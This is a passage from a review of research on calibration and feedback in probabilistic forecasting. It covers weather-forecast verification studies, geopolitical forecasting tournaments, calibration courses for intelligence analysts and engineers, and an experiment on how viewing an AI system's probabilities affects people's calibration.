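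The evidence for performance feedback is stronger. Only the students who received it improved their overall accuracy significantly. In the first week 12% of them beat the forecaster who treated all ranges alike, and in the fourth week 56% did. In the group that saw the price changes beside their own forecasts, the share rose from 13% to 25%.

The students who received performance feedback also discriminated slightly better. By the end, they assigned a range about 3 percentage points more probability, on average, when the price fell in it than when it did not, up from less than 2 points at the start. This is consistent with the art-history results, because the students' feedback included how often prices had landed in each range, which is information about the market as well as their own performance.

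All three groups learned to expect smaller price changes. In the group that received only prices, 44% of forecasts at first gave more than a 60% chance of a change of over 5% in either direction. By the fourth week, 19% did. Seeing a week's results for 34 stocks gives people a fair idea of how common large changes are, even if they never review their own forecasts.

### Judging noise in time series

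Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, tested whether feedback could also improve ranges. People looked at a time series (values recorded one after another) and gave a range they thought had a certain probability of containing the true value. They then received feedback and gave ranges for new series. The series differed in several ways, including how much random noise they had and whether they had a trend.

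Participants in Bolger and Önkal-Atay's study were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. Like the Harvard students whose trainers urged them to spread their ranges, they had an obvious way to improve without learning anything about the task. They could change the stated probability as well as the range, so they could have switched to 99% and given enormous ranges. The researchers checked for this hedging and found that it did not account for the improvement. Participants had mainly learned to judge how noisy each series was.

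Learning to judge how noisy each series is is more useful than learning simply to give wider ranges. Suppose half the series have noise with a standard deviation of 5 and the other half 15, and someone wants ranges that contain the true value 80% of the time. A range of 13 on either side of the best guess achieves this on average, but it contains the true value 99% of the time for the quiet series and only 61% for the noisy ones. If the next batch is all noisy, the person will look badly overconfident. Someone who can judge the noise would use about 6 on either side for the quiet series and 19 for the noisy ones, and would be calibrated for both.

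It also blurs the distinction between the two abilities in the art-history experiment. Learning to judge the noise in a series is substantive expertise, because the noise is a property of the task. But the noise also determines how wide the ranges should be, so learning more about the task can improve calibration too.

### Why single outcomes teach so little

In the football experiment, people found out the results every time and hardly improved. Pulford and Colman had a similar result with 150 students, who answered 20 questions from the board game *Trivial Pursuit*. Half the students heard the correct answer after each question. Pulford and Colman reasoned that such feedback would be of little use when hard and easy questions are mixed, because the last answer is little help in judging the next question. They therefore gave each student questions of only one difficulty level. Even so, the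 feedback had no significant effect. Students became better calibrated on the hard questions as they went along, whether or not they heard the answers.

No single outcome can show whether a 70% forecast was right. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks it equally likely that rain falls on 70% or on only 50% of the days given a 70% chance. One wet day raises the probability that the 70% figure is correct from 50% to only 58%, and one dry day lowers it to 38%. The forecaster needs about 35 such days on average to become 95% sure which figure is correct.

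The forecaster must also group the outcomes by the probability stated, which is hard to do from memory. A person may remember that it rained last Tuesday but not whether the forecast was 60% or 80%. A calibration curve shows the outcomes already grouped, which is probably why looking at a curve once or twice can improve calibration more than weeks of seeing individual results.

In principle, a learner could manage without a written record by keeping a running correction. For example, a forecaster could remember a current number for the feeling that used to mean 70%. Each time they had that feeling, they would state the number, then move it a tenth of the way towards 100% if it rained or towards 0% if it did not. If it rains on half of those days, the number will drift down to about 50% but keep fluctuating, typically by 11 points in either direction. Moving it only a fiftieth of the way reduces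 the fluctuation to about 5 points, but it then takes 34 outcomes to correct half of the original error. The forecaster would also need a separate number for each level of confidence.

Outcomes are more informative when they are surprising. Someone who says 95% but is right only 75% of the time makes a mistake on one in four answers, five times as often as they would if the 95% were accurate. In a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who were told the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who weren't told remained overconfident.

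Feedback that surprises people less can worsen calibration. Stankov and Crawford found in 1997 that telling people the answers on a vocabulary test made them more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. The same year, Petrusic and Baranski reported in *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* that feedback after every judgment improved calibration when the task was mostly hard but worsened it when mostly easy. Stone and Opel suggest that outcome feedback reduces overconfidence only when it accurately shows people how well they are doing overall, and so works as performance feedback.

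Outcomes can also teach people about the task itself. Baranski and Petrusic (1994) found that feedback after each judgment on difficult perceptual tasks improved resolution but not calibration. Weather forecasters, who predict related items in Keren's sense, may have learned calibration by tracking how often rain followed particular weather conditions rather than how often it followed their own forecasts. A forecaster who knows that a certain wind brings rain 70% of the time can say 70% and be well calibrated without checking their own record.

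## Forecasters under changed conditions, 1982–2026

A forecaster who is calibrated because they know how often a certain wind brings rain will stay calibrated only while that frequency holds. They could also become less calibrated if they start predicting rarer events or join an employer with its own rules about which numbers to publish. Researchers have studied working forecasters in each of these situations.

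### Tornadoes

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. According to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a note from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, he claimed an accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6% for the first three months, depending on the time and district. A critic pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% accurate.

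Forecasters also find it hard to learn from outcomes when events are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to tornadoes that occur 4% of the time. If the test is a gap of two standard errors, it takes about 200 forecasts to have an even chance of detecting the error, and a tornado will follow only about eight of them. Each tornado report therefore has a large effect on the result, and the reports are not very reliable. *Comparing Historic Preliminary SPC Tornado Storm Reports to the Final Number*, by Carlson, Brooks and colleagues, describes problems caused by inconsistent reporting to local forecast offices, which use the unfiltered reports to estimate the number of tornadoes.

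Forecasters may also deliberately overstate the chance of a tornado, because missing one is much worse than raising a false alarm. *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* (Murphy, 1991) discusses overforecasting of rare and severe weather and whether forecasters' statements match their beliefs.

Murphy and Winkler published an experiment with probabilistic tornado forecasts in 1982. In 1997 and 1998, two forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center, the US office that issues tornado and severe thunderstorm watches, ran their own while on duty. *Subjective Tornado Probability Forecasts in Severe Weather Watches*, by Vescio and Thompson, reports the results for 166 watches, which typically covered about 25,000 square miles. Before issuing each watch, the forecaster gave the chance of at least one tornado in the area and of three or more, choosing from 1%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

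The probabilities were well calibrated. For example, at least one tornado occurred in 47% of the watches given a 50% chance. The reliability term was 0.004 for one or more tornadoes and 0.003 for three or more. With only 166 forecasts spread over six probabilities, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.004 by chance. The forecasts also helped distinguish watches that had tornadoes from those that didn't. Tornadoes occurred in 63 of the watches, so a constant forecast of 38% would have had a Brier score of about 0.24 for one or more tornadoes. The forecasters scored 0.19, which is better.

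However, an event that happens 38% of the time is not rare. Forecasters have already picked out the dangerous days by the time they issue a watch, so the experiment shows little about whether people can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance. Its only two participants also designed it, and they took part when they had time.

The same two forecasters did much worse when they predicted how strong the worst tornado would be. Of the 52 watches for which they predicted a strong tornado, 21 had no tornado and only eight had a strong one. They gave no probabilities with these predictions, which may therefore reflect caution about dangerous storms rather than miscalibrated beliefs. The official scale also rates tornadoes by the damage they do, so a powerful tornado over empty fields may be rated weak, and feedback based on these ratings would partly reflect where the buildings are.

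Nowicki found that forecasters' knowledge did not guarantee calibration for night-time tornadoes. When forecasters estimated the chance of a tornado under particular atmospheric conditions, their estimates differed from a statistical model's averages.

In a much larger evaluation, Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher studied the Storm Prediction Center's convective outlooks, which give probabilities for severe storms across the country. They used eight years of outlooks for the current day and four and a half years for the following two days. Forecasters showed the most skill for severe wind and the least for tornadoes. The order was reversed for the most severe storms, so rarity alone does not determine how well forecasters do.

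### Warmer and wetter years

By the end of 1990, the Weather Service office in Pittsburgh had spent two years forecasting 24-hour rainfall for eight river basins, twice a day. Each forecast was a single amount, so flood forecasters could not tell how far to trust it. The University of Virginia's *Probabilistic quantitative precipitation forecasting* describes a system that replaced the single amount with probabilities. The system showed forecasters how often rainfall had exceeded various amounts in each basin and month, to help them calibrate their judgment. Forecasters also attended training workshops and learned to interpret statistics on their own performance.

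Climate records like these help only if the coming years resemble the past ones. In a 1999 paper, Krzysztofowicz and Sigrest used 6,159 rainfall forecasts made at Pittsburgh between 1990 and 1995 to check whether the forecasters adapted when the rainfall changed. Adapting is difficult even with two forecasts a day. If rainfall has a 10% chance of exceeding some amount according to the records, but exceeds it in 20% of a month's sixty forecast periods, the gap is about two and a half standard errors when the periods are treated as independent. This greatly overstates the evidence of a change, because each 24-hour period overlaps the next by half and a single storm can count twice.

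Forecasters at the US Climate Prediction Center clearly did not adapt in their long-range outlooks from the same decade. Each month from December 1994, the Center issued outlooks for the next month and for thirteen overlapping three-month seasons, the last beginning about a year ahead. For each of 102 areas, forecasters stated the chance that the temperature would fall in the coolest, middle or warmest third of the range for 1961–90, and did the same for precipitation. They used several kinds of guidance but set the final probabilities by their own judgment.

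*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) compared the outlooks with what happened. The table gives the results for the seasonal outlooks with the shortest lead times, which were half a month for temperature and up to two and a half months for precipitation. The slope is how many percentage points the observed frequency rose for each extra point of stated probability. A slope above 1 indicates underconfidence, and one below 1 overconfidence.

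| Outcome | Average stated chance | How often it happened | Slope | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 35% | 49% | 1.85 | 0.0121 |
| Cool | 32% | 25% | 1.02 | 0.0073 |
| Wet | 34% | 47% | 0.78 | 0.0047 |
| Dry | 33% | 24% | 0.35 | 0.0014 |

On average, the forecasters gave each outcome roughly the one-third chance it had in 1961–90. But 1995–98 was warmer and wetter, and almost half of the temperatures fell in what had been the warmest third. Wilks compares anyone who took the outlooks at face value to a gambler who does not know that one of the dice has a second 6 in place of its 3.

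The temperature forecasters were still good at telling which areas and seasons were more likely to be warm, but the baseline probability they started from was too low. According to the line Wilks fitted to the results, it was warm about 21% of the time when they said 20%, 46% when they said one third, and 77% when they said 50%.

The Brier score obscures this because it combines reliability and resolution. For warm seasons, the 14-point error in the average forecast adds 0.138², or 0.019, to the reliability term, which is more than the 0.012 that the forecasters gained from resolution. They therefore scored worse than a constant forecast of 49%, though nobody could have known that figure in advance. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes, another common measure, would not have revealed the error in the average because such an error does not affect it.

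Discrimination for precipitation was poor in the north-central and north-eastern states. Most of the slopes there were negative, meaning that wet seasons tended to be less common when forecasters gave them a higher chance. Wilks considered these forecasts probably useless.

Where discrimination was good, a simple recalibration could have repaired the probabilities:

corrected probability = *a* × (stated probability − average stated probability) + actual frequency

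The constant *a* corrects underconfidence or overconfidence, and the other terms correct the average. For warm seasons at the shortest lead time, *a* was 2.1, which raised a stated chance of 40% to about 60%. Wilks warns that this correction fits the years it came from better than it would fit new ones. By 1999 the Center had recognised the bias and begun to allow for changing averages. Applying the old correction to the improved outlooks would have corrected the same error twice, and might have overstated the chance of warmth by as much as the forecasters had once understated it.

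These forecasters received much slower and scarcer feedback than daily rain forecasters do. They had to wait months for an outcome, and four years contain only sixteen non-overlapping seasons. The 102 areas did not make up for this, because a typical map had three or fewer major features and forecasts for neighbouring areas were usually right or wrong together. After one or two warm winters, a forecaster could reasonably have attributed the results to luck. The case therefore fits the usual explanation of forecasters' calibration, but it also shows that calibration can depend on an assumption about the base rate that nobody has had reason to question.

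### Rain on The Weather Channel

The Weather Channel is an American company that provides forecasts on television and online. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected its probability of precipitation forecasts every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They compared 169,163 forecasts with official rain records. The forecasts covered 42 places and were made up to nine days ahead.

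The company's same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained only 18.0% of the time. The excess was 8.6 percentage points in the warm half of the year and 2.9 in the cool half. About four of the five points of overall excess came from forecasts of 20%, which made up 28% of same-day forecasts but were followed by rain only 5.5% of the time. Same-day probabilities from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

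#### Why a provider may overstate rain

The company may have been hedging against complaints about unexpected rain, as the Salt Lake City forecasters may have done half a century earlier. A provider that wants to keep its audience might treat errors on wet days as more costly. Suppose it counts squared errors on wet days *c* times as heavily as those on dry days. If the true chance of rain is *p*, the best probability for it to state is

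cp / (cp + 1 − p).

If *c* is about 4.3, a provider with a general preference for erring on the side of rain should say 20% when the true chance is 5.5% and 81% when it is 50%. The Weather Channel did not inflate 50% chances like this, so such a preference does not fit its record. A narrower motive might fit, because if viewers take anything below 20% as a promise of a dry day, the company only needs to overstate small chances.

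Bickel and Kim instead suspect the software. The company's forecasters edited the probabilities only indirectly. They changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and an algorithm then changed the underlying numbers as little as possible to match. Any PoP up to 29% counted as dry, and the algorithm seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent. This could explain why the company forecast 10% only half as often as 20%. It might also explain the larger excess in summer, when forecasters presumably have more reason to add isolated thunderstorms.

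The excess arose even though another of the company's rules should have had the opposite effect. The company defined the PoP for a twelve-hour period as the highest PoP for any single hour. The chance of rain at some time in twelve hours is at least as high as the chance in any one of those hours, and usually higher, so good hourly probabilities would have produced twelve-hour PoPs that were too low.

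#### The missing 50%

The company also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Of its 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 gave a 60% chance and only 95 gave 50%. Bickel, Floehr and Kim explain in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that the company did this deliberately because it believed people would take 50% as an admission that it did not know. But it rained on only about a fifth of days, so a 50% chance meant that rain was much more likely than usual.

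Forecasting a 60% chance of rain when the true chance is 50% adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. The company's bigger mistake was to use such high probabilities so far ahead. In its forecasts for nine days ahead, it rained no more than 32% of the time whatever probability the company had stated, so each forecast of 60% added at least 0.28², or 0.078, to the expected score.

#### Three providers compared

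Bickel and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with almost 13 million PoPs for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. They compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service and with CustomWeather, a company that sells forecasts to other businesses. The skill score in the table is the proportion by which the forecasts improved on the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate.

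| Provider | Days ahead | Average PoP, cool season | Rain | Skill | Average PoP, warm season | Rain | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service | 1 | 20.1% | 21.8% | 0.469 | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.358 |
| Weather Service | 3 | 16.8% | 21.8% | 0.329 | 15.8% | 21.9% | 0.223 |
| Weather Channel | 1 | 24.8% | 21.6% | 0.420 | 22.5% | 21.8% | 0.330 |
| Weather Channel | 3 | 19.6% | 21.6% | 0.269 | 19.2% | 21.8% | 0.199 |
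| Weather Channel | 8 | 23.9% | 21.6% | −0.041 | 24.9% | 22.1% | −0.093 |

The Weather Channel no longer overstated the chance of rain overall, and its PoPs averaged about one percentage point too low across all lead times studied. The new study did not include same-day forecasts, where the excess had been largest, but next-day forecasts had also improved, from 3.4 points too high to about 2. The reason is unclear. The company may have changed its software, but the two studies also covered different places and years. The company still avoided PoPs of 50%, as one would expect of a deliberate policy, because feedback can show that a probability is wrong without removing the reason for publishing it.

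The Weather Service's PoPs were too low, particularly at three days ahead, partly because of how its website displayed them. The site did not show chances of 0% and usually left out 10% as well. Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, assuming that most readers would do the same. A forecaster who believed there was a 10% chance of rain could therefore look overconfident that the day would be dry.

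Despite this, the Weather Service was more skilful than The Weather Channel at each lead time they shared. Its forecasts for western states had a slight advantage because they covered an earlier period of the day, but it also did better in the Northeast, where both covered the same period.

CustomWeather stated its PoPs for up to six days ahead in steps of one percentage point, rather than the 10 or 20 points that Stallard had recommended. In most cases rain was more frequent at each step than at the one below, which shows how finely a forecaster can use the probability scale.

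### What people add to the guidance

The Weather Channel's forecasters rarely changed the computer's probabilities for more than six days ahead, so the longer forecasts show how the computer guidance performed without them. Bickel and Kim conclude that the forecasters added considerable skill at shorter lead times, because performance was much worse beyond six days. But forecasting gets harder with each extra day anyway, and a fair comparison has to allow for this.

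Bickel and Kim report correlations between PoPs and outcomes, which allow a rough check. The square of each correlation is the skill score the PoPs would have after the best linear recalibration, so it measures how much information they contained, even if they were poorly calibrated.

| Days ahead | Actual skill score | Skill score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 8.4% |
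| 6 | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 8 | −12.0% | 3.1% |
| 9 | −8.2% | 2.5% |

The information in the forecasts declined fairly smoothly, with no sudden drop at the point where people stopped editing, but calibration collapsed there. This suggests that at the longer end of their range, the forecasters contributed mainly by keeping the probabilities moderate when they had little information. This was useful to the public, but a statistical correction could have done the same.

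Something other than the lack of human editing may have caused the collapse. CustomWeather's cool-season skill score fell from 0.154 at six days to −0.099 at seven. Its founder told Bickel and colleagues that from day seven on, the company had only coarse data without proper PoPs and had to derive them from predicted rainfall totals. The Weather Channel's guidance could also have been worse for the later days. A better test would compare the computer's probability with the edited one for the same place and day, as Murphy and Winkler did in Great Falls and Seattle.

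Human judgment has a more definite role in US severe-storm outlooks. A Storm Prediction Center guide archived in 2008 describes the probabilities in these outlooks as forecasters' own best estimates, not automatic computer output. McCloskey, Loken and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, on 627 days of model forecasts and hail reports from 2018 to 2020. They then looked for situations in which its hail probabilities differed from the human ones by at least one outlook category, to find out when the machine was most and least likely to add value. *WoFS and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, by Gallo, Clark and colleagues, examines how a new system of model guidance affected the hourly severe-weather forecasts that people made in a 2021 experiment.

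A published chance of rain may therefore involve very little human judgment. In The Weather Channel's forecasts of 2004–06, an algorithm could derive the PoP for tomorrow from a forecaster's choice of words, and a computer usually produced the PoP for next week without human input. Neither is good evidence of how well people judge probabilities unless the researcher also knows what the forecaster believed before the software and publishing rules were applied.

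## Training courses, tournaments and new tests of transfer, 2011–2026

Psychologists had disagreed since the early 1990s about whether people can learn calibration as a general skill. Niu and Harvey (2022) quote both sides in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*. In 1992, Russo and Schoemaker called good calibration "a teachable, learnable skill" and expected timely feedback to reduce overconfidence in almost every profession. In 1994, McClelland and Bolger replied that the evidence for outcome feedback on its own was not encouraging. Most of the available experiments were small and lasted a few hours or weeks. From 2011, a tournament in forecasting world politics provided far more data.

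### An hour of training before a year of forecasts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament until 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as the United Nations General Assembly recognising a Palestinian state. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses three years of forecasts from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The data cover almost half a million forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions.

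The researchers randomly assigned people to forecast alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without training. Those assigned to training completed an hour of it online before their first forecast. They learned to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. They also read about the risks of overconfidence and of too much caution. Finally, they took a short knowledge test, stated their confidence in each answer, and found out how accurate they had been.

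In the table, confidence is the probability that people gave to the outcome they thought most likely.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved overconfidence among people who worked alone. The reduction among people in teams was similar in size but not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In both groups, about two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. The benefit did not fade over time.

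This is the best evidence that people can learn calibration as a general skill. Forecasters were randomly assigned to large groups, then answered questions about politics all over the world that were not in their training. But there was little overconfidence to correct, since even the untrained groups were off by only 3 or 4 points on average. Training also did not eliminate the worst errors. People declared themselves certain in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in only 84% of those, and accuracy dropped near 100% confidence in all four groups.

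Experience improved calibration less than training did. Forecasters in their second or third year were about as well calibrated as those in their first, although they had learned the outcomes and seen their Brier scores on a leaderboard. Slow feedback may explain this. The average question stayed open for 114 days, and the average forecaster answered 65 questions. For someone who gets 63% right, the proportion correct over 65 independent questions has a standard error of 6 percentage points. This is more than the overconfidence of any group in the table, so most forecasters could not have detected their own miscalibration from their results. A weather forecaster who makes two rain forecasts a day collects 65 outcomes in about a month.

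#### Effects on accuracy

The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the tournament's four years. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, looked only at newcomers in the second, third and fourth years, and found that the 214 with training were not significantly more accurate than the 199 without it. With groups of that size, the chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation is only about even, so the result can't rule out a small benefit.

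A separate tournament in 2019, described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023), produced a much larger gain. The researchers gave some forecasters about half an hour of cartoon-style training, while others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group was more accurate afterwards by 0.56 standard deviations (*d* = 0.56). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained forecaster did better than about 71% of the untrained ones. However, many forecasters could see computer forecasts, and the training covered how far to trust them. People who learned to use those forecasts well would become more accurate without learning anything about the limits of their own knowledge.

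### Practice apps

Companies and charities now offer calibration training to the public. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes Calibrate Your Judgment, an app that ClearerThinking.org developed with the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Users answer thousands of questions on subjects including trivia, politics and simple mathematics. They get a score after each answer and can view their calibration curve at any time, so the app combines outcome feedback with performance feedback.

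Much of the work went into designing the scores. In Greenberg's tests, users found it confusing to gain points for a wrong answer or lose them for a right one, and they expected a 50% guess to score zero. Greenberg also wanted users to see immediately whether they had done well, partly because animals learn faster when a reward follows quickly.

Quick points may be a poor guide to calibration, though. A version of the Brier score that meets these conditions would give 24 points for a right answer at 90% confidence and take away 56 for a wrong one. Someone who says 90% but is right only 75% of the time would gain points on three questions out of four and average 4 points a question, compared with 6.25 if they said 75%. Because overconfident players can still gain points, they probably have to learn calibration mostly from the calibration curve.

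### Seventy intelligence analysts

Independent researchers rarely test commercial training. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports one such test, with 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who had an average of five years' experience. An intelligence organisation that had used the course asked for the study, and the government paid the normal price for the licences.

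The online course, from Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours. Trainees watch six video modules and take six calibration tests. After each test, they see the right answers and a summary of their record. They also learn two techniques. In the "equivalent bet", they imagine choosing between two ways to win $1,000. They can win if their answer is right, or they can spin a wheel whose chance of paying out equals their stated confidence. A person who claims to be 90% sure but would rather spin the wheel should lower the number. In the "premortem", they assume their answer is wrong and explain why, much as people did in the 1980 experiment on reasons for confidence.

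About a week before the course and usually within a few days after it, each analyst answered 40 questions about the populations of large cities. For half of the questions, analysts judged whether a statement was true or false, such as that New York had more people than Tokyo, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. For the other half, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. The course covered both formats, but with questions on many other subjects.

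| | 90% ranges | True/false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | Overconfident | Underconfident |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | Much smaller (*d* = 1.05) | Slightly larger, not significant (*d* = 0.22) |
| Direction of change | Less overconfident (*d* = 1.17) | More underconfident (*d* = 0.37) |

Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so the gain on ranges is large. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 85% of the analysts would have improved. The loss on true/false statements is smaller but hard to dismiss. Accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Lower accuracy alone would have made the analysts less underconfident, but they became more underconfident, so their confidence must have fallen by more than their accuracy did.

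Averaged across the two tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. The final figure was close to zero because underconfidence about statements cancelled out overconfidence about ranges, so the average alone would have hidden both errors.

#### The bias-shift explanation

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made the analysts less confident. The analysts lowered their confidence both where it was too high and where it was too low. If they had become better at monitoring their own knowledge, they would have raised it where it was too low. A general shift in bias toward lower confidence helps only people who start out overconfident.

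The same explanation fits the trainees of 1980, whose confidence fell but did not become more responsive to difficulty. Extrapolation from their results suggested that they would be underconfident by about 11 points on a test where they got 80% of the answers right. The analysts' true/false test was about that easy, and they were underconfident by an average of 12 points over both rounds.

As further evidence, Kelly and Mandel point out that analysts who improved more on ranges did not tend to improve more on statements (the correlation between the two gains was −0.06). If the course had improved a general ability to monitor one's own knowledge, one would expect a positive correlation.

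This part of the argument is weaker. If the course had made some analysts more cautious in general and others less so, their changes in bias on the two tasks should also have been correlated, but the correlation was −0.10. Taken at face value, the lack of correlation is evidence against a general shift in confidence as much as against a general improvement in self-monitoring. It may also reflect noise, because for someone who gets 80% right, the difference between two 20-question scores varies by about 13 points by chance alone. That would hide most real differences in how much people had learned.

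The study also had no control group, so practice may have caused some of the changes. Because Kelly and Mandel compared average confidence with average accuracy, errors at different confidence levels could cancel out. An analyst who had learned to be less sure of weak answers and surer of strong ones might have shown no change.

#### A one-sided course

Kelly and Mandel also suggest that the problem may lie in this particular course. Its material deals much more with overconfidence than with underconfidence. Trainees hear several times that they will probably be overconfident, especially at first. The tables for interpreting their scores have two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. For ranges, trainees are told to start "extremely wide". In the premortem, they look for reasons why they are wrong, even if they are already too cautious.

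On this view, a course that gave equal attention to overconfidence and underconfidence might have raised the analysts' confidence about statements. The tournament training discussed both errors and still worked mostly by lowering confidence, but those forecasters needed that correction because they were overconfident to begin with.

In earlier work on more than 2,000 forecasts, Mandel and Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. If analysts usually make that error in their daily work, a course that lowers their confidence could make their forecasts less informative, even though it improves their ranges.

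### Outcomes without a course

A few experiments in Niu and Harvey's review suggest that feedback sometimes helps underconfident people by raising their confidence. In 1996 Subbotin asked people which of two European capitals or countries was larger. Telling them the answers reduced their underconfidence on easy questions but did not change their overconfidence on hard ones. It made no difference at any level of difficulty when the questions were on unrelated subjects.

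In 1993, Winman and Juslin had people judge which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. People who learned after each answer whether they were right lost their overconfidence by the fourth block of questions, while people without feedback stayed overconfident. Other people judged which of two weights was heavier and were underconfident, and feedback did not reduce their underconfidence.

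From results like these, Niu and Harvey conclude that outcome feedback helps with related questions but not with unrelated ones or with judgments of what people see and feel. These results are good support for Keren's idea of related items, because Subbotin directly varied how related the questions were. However, one experiment from 1992 found that outcome feedback reduced overconfidence about unrelated questions when people answered on a computer. It found no such effect when they answered on paper, and each group had only ten people.

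Niu and Harvey then ran their own test with inflation forecasts. People saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, predicted the next year's figure, and stated the chance that their prediction was within 20% of the true figure. They did this for 20 countries. One group learned the true figure after each of the first ten predictions but not after the last ten, and another group never learned the true figures. The analysis covered 87 people.

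| | First ten countries | Last ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence with feedback | 24 points | 24 points |
| Overconfidence without feedback | 29 points | 38 points |

Feedback mainly stopped overconfidence from growing. People without it became more confident as they went along, presumably because they thought practice was making them better. The difference between the groups remained after feedback stopped, so feedback did more than temporarily motivate people to try harder. In a second experiment, more frequent feedback had no greater effect.

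The benefit was limited. Both groups had Brier scores between 0.28 and 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Feedback reduced overconfidence by about the same amount on hard and easy predictions, so the hard–easy effect remained as strong as before. It also roughly halved people's tendency to overestimate future inflation, but their predictions became more erratic and the average error did not change. Feedback again seems to have shifted overall confidence, this time without a course or any warnings about overconfidence.

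### From general knowledge to petroleum engineering

Oil companies often ask engineers and geologists to give ranges for uncertain quantities. A single general calibration course could replace separate training for each speciality, at lower cost, if people apply what they learn to their own subject. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, with 54 petroleum-engineering students and recent graduates in Adelaide.

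Participants first gave 80% confidence ranges for 30 general-knowledge questions. The researchers divided them into two groups with similar scores and sent each person in one group a document with their calibration curve, a comparison with other participants, and advice to give wider ranges. Both groups then answered 20 new general-knowledge questions and 20 questions about petroleum engineering.

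In the trained group, the share of general-knowledge ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% to 59%. This was significantly better than the untrained group, but well short of 80%. On the petroleum questions, the share was about 50% in both groups.

Babadimas and colleagues hesitate to conclude that nothing transferred, because the trained group's 50% on petroleum was significantly better than its starting point of 42%. They suggest that about half of the benefit may have carried over. But the untrained group did as well on petroleum without any feedback, and comparing the two groups is the fairer test. With so few people, though, that comparison could easily have missed a small benefit.

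The groups also differed in ways that could have affected the result. Two people who failed a quiz on the training document moved into the untrained group, and 72% of that group had already taken a course that covered calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. The earlier course seems to have had little lasting effect, since people who had taken it were about as badly calibrated as everyone else.

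The students may not have realised that advice about trivia also applied to engineering. Babadimas and colleagues propose testing this by telling people to use their training on the new questions. If that were enough, transfer would be easy to achieve. The students may instead have learned how much to widen their ranges for trivia, but not for a subject they had studied for years.

### Three ways to display the same AI

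Personal feedback takes a lot of work, because a trainer may need 100 or more answers to measure one person's calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites Stone and colleagues (2023) as an example of training that combines expert instruction with personal feedback, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues' app-based training (2024) as an example that takes several sessions. The paper also cites Martin and Mandel (2025) for the view that outcome feedback and scoring rules do not improve calibration, a more pessimistic conclusion than Niu and Harvey's. It reports an experiment on a less demanding method, in which people simply looked at an AI system's probabilities.

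The 300 participants, novices recruited online, looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the cells were blasts. In the first phase, participants judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. In the second, they judged 100 more and saw an AI system's prediction after each one. In the third, they worked without feedback or AI, and the analysis used their judgments of 120 new cells.

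The AI system was right about 94% of the time in every condition, but each group of 100 people saw its predictions in a different form:

- Original probabilities. These were too cautious for such an accurate system, because the developers had trained it on human probability judgments.
- Recalibrated probabilities. These matched the system's accuracy, and over 80% of them were at or beyond 10% or 90%.
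- Categories. Participants saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their average reliability term, where lower is better, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. It hardly changed in the other two groups.

The improvement came from less extreme answers. The researchers described each person's calibration curve with the formula

log odds that the cell is a blast = α × log odds of the stated probability + β,

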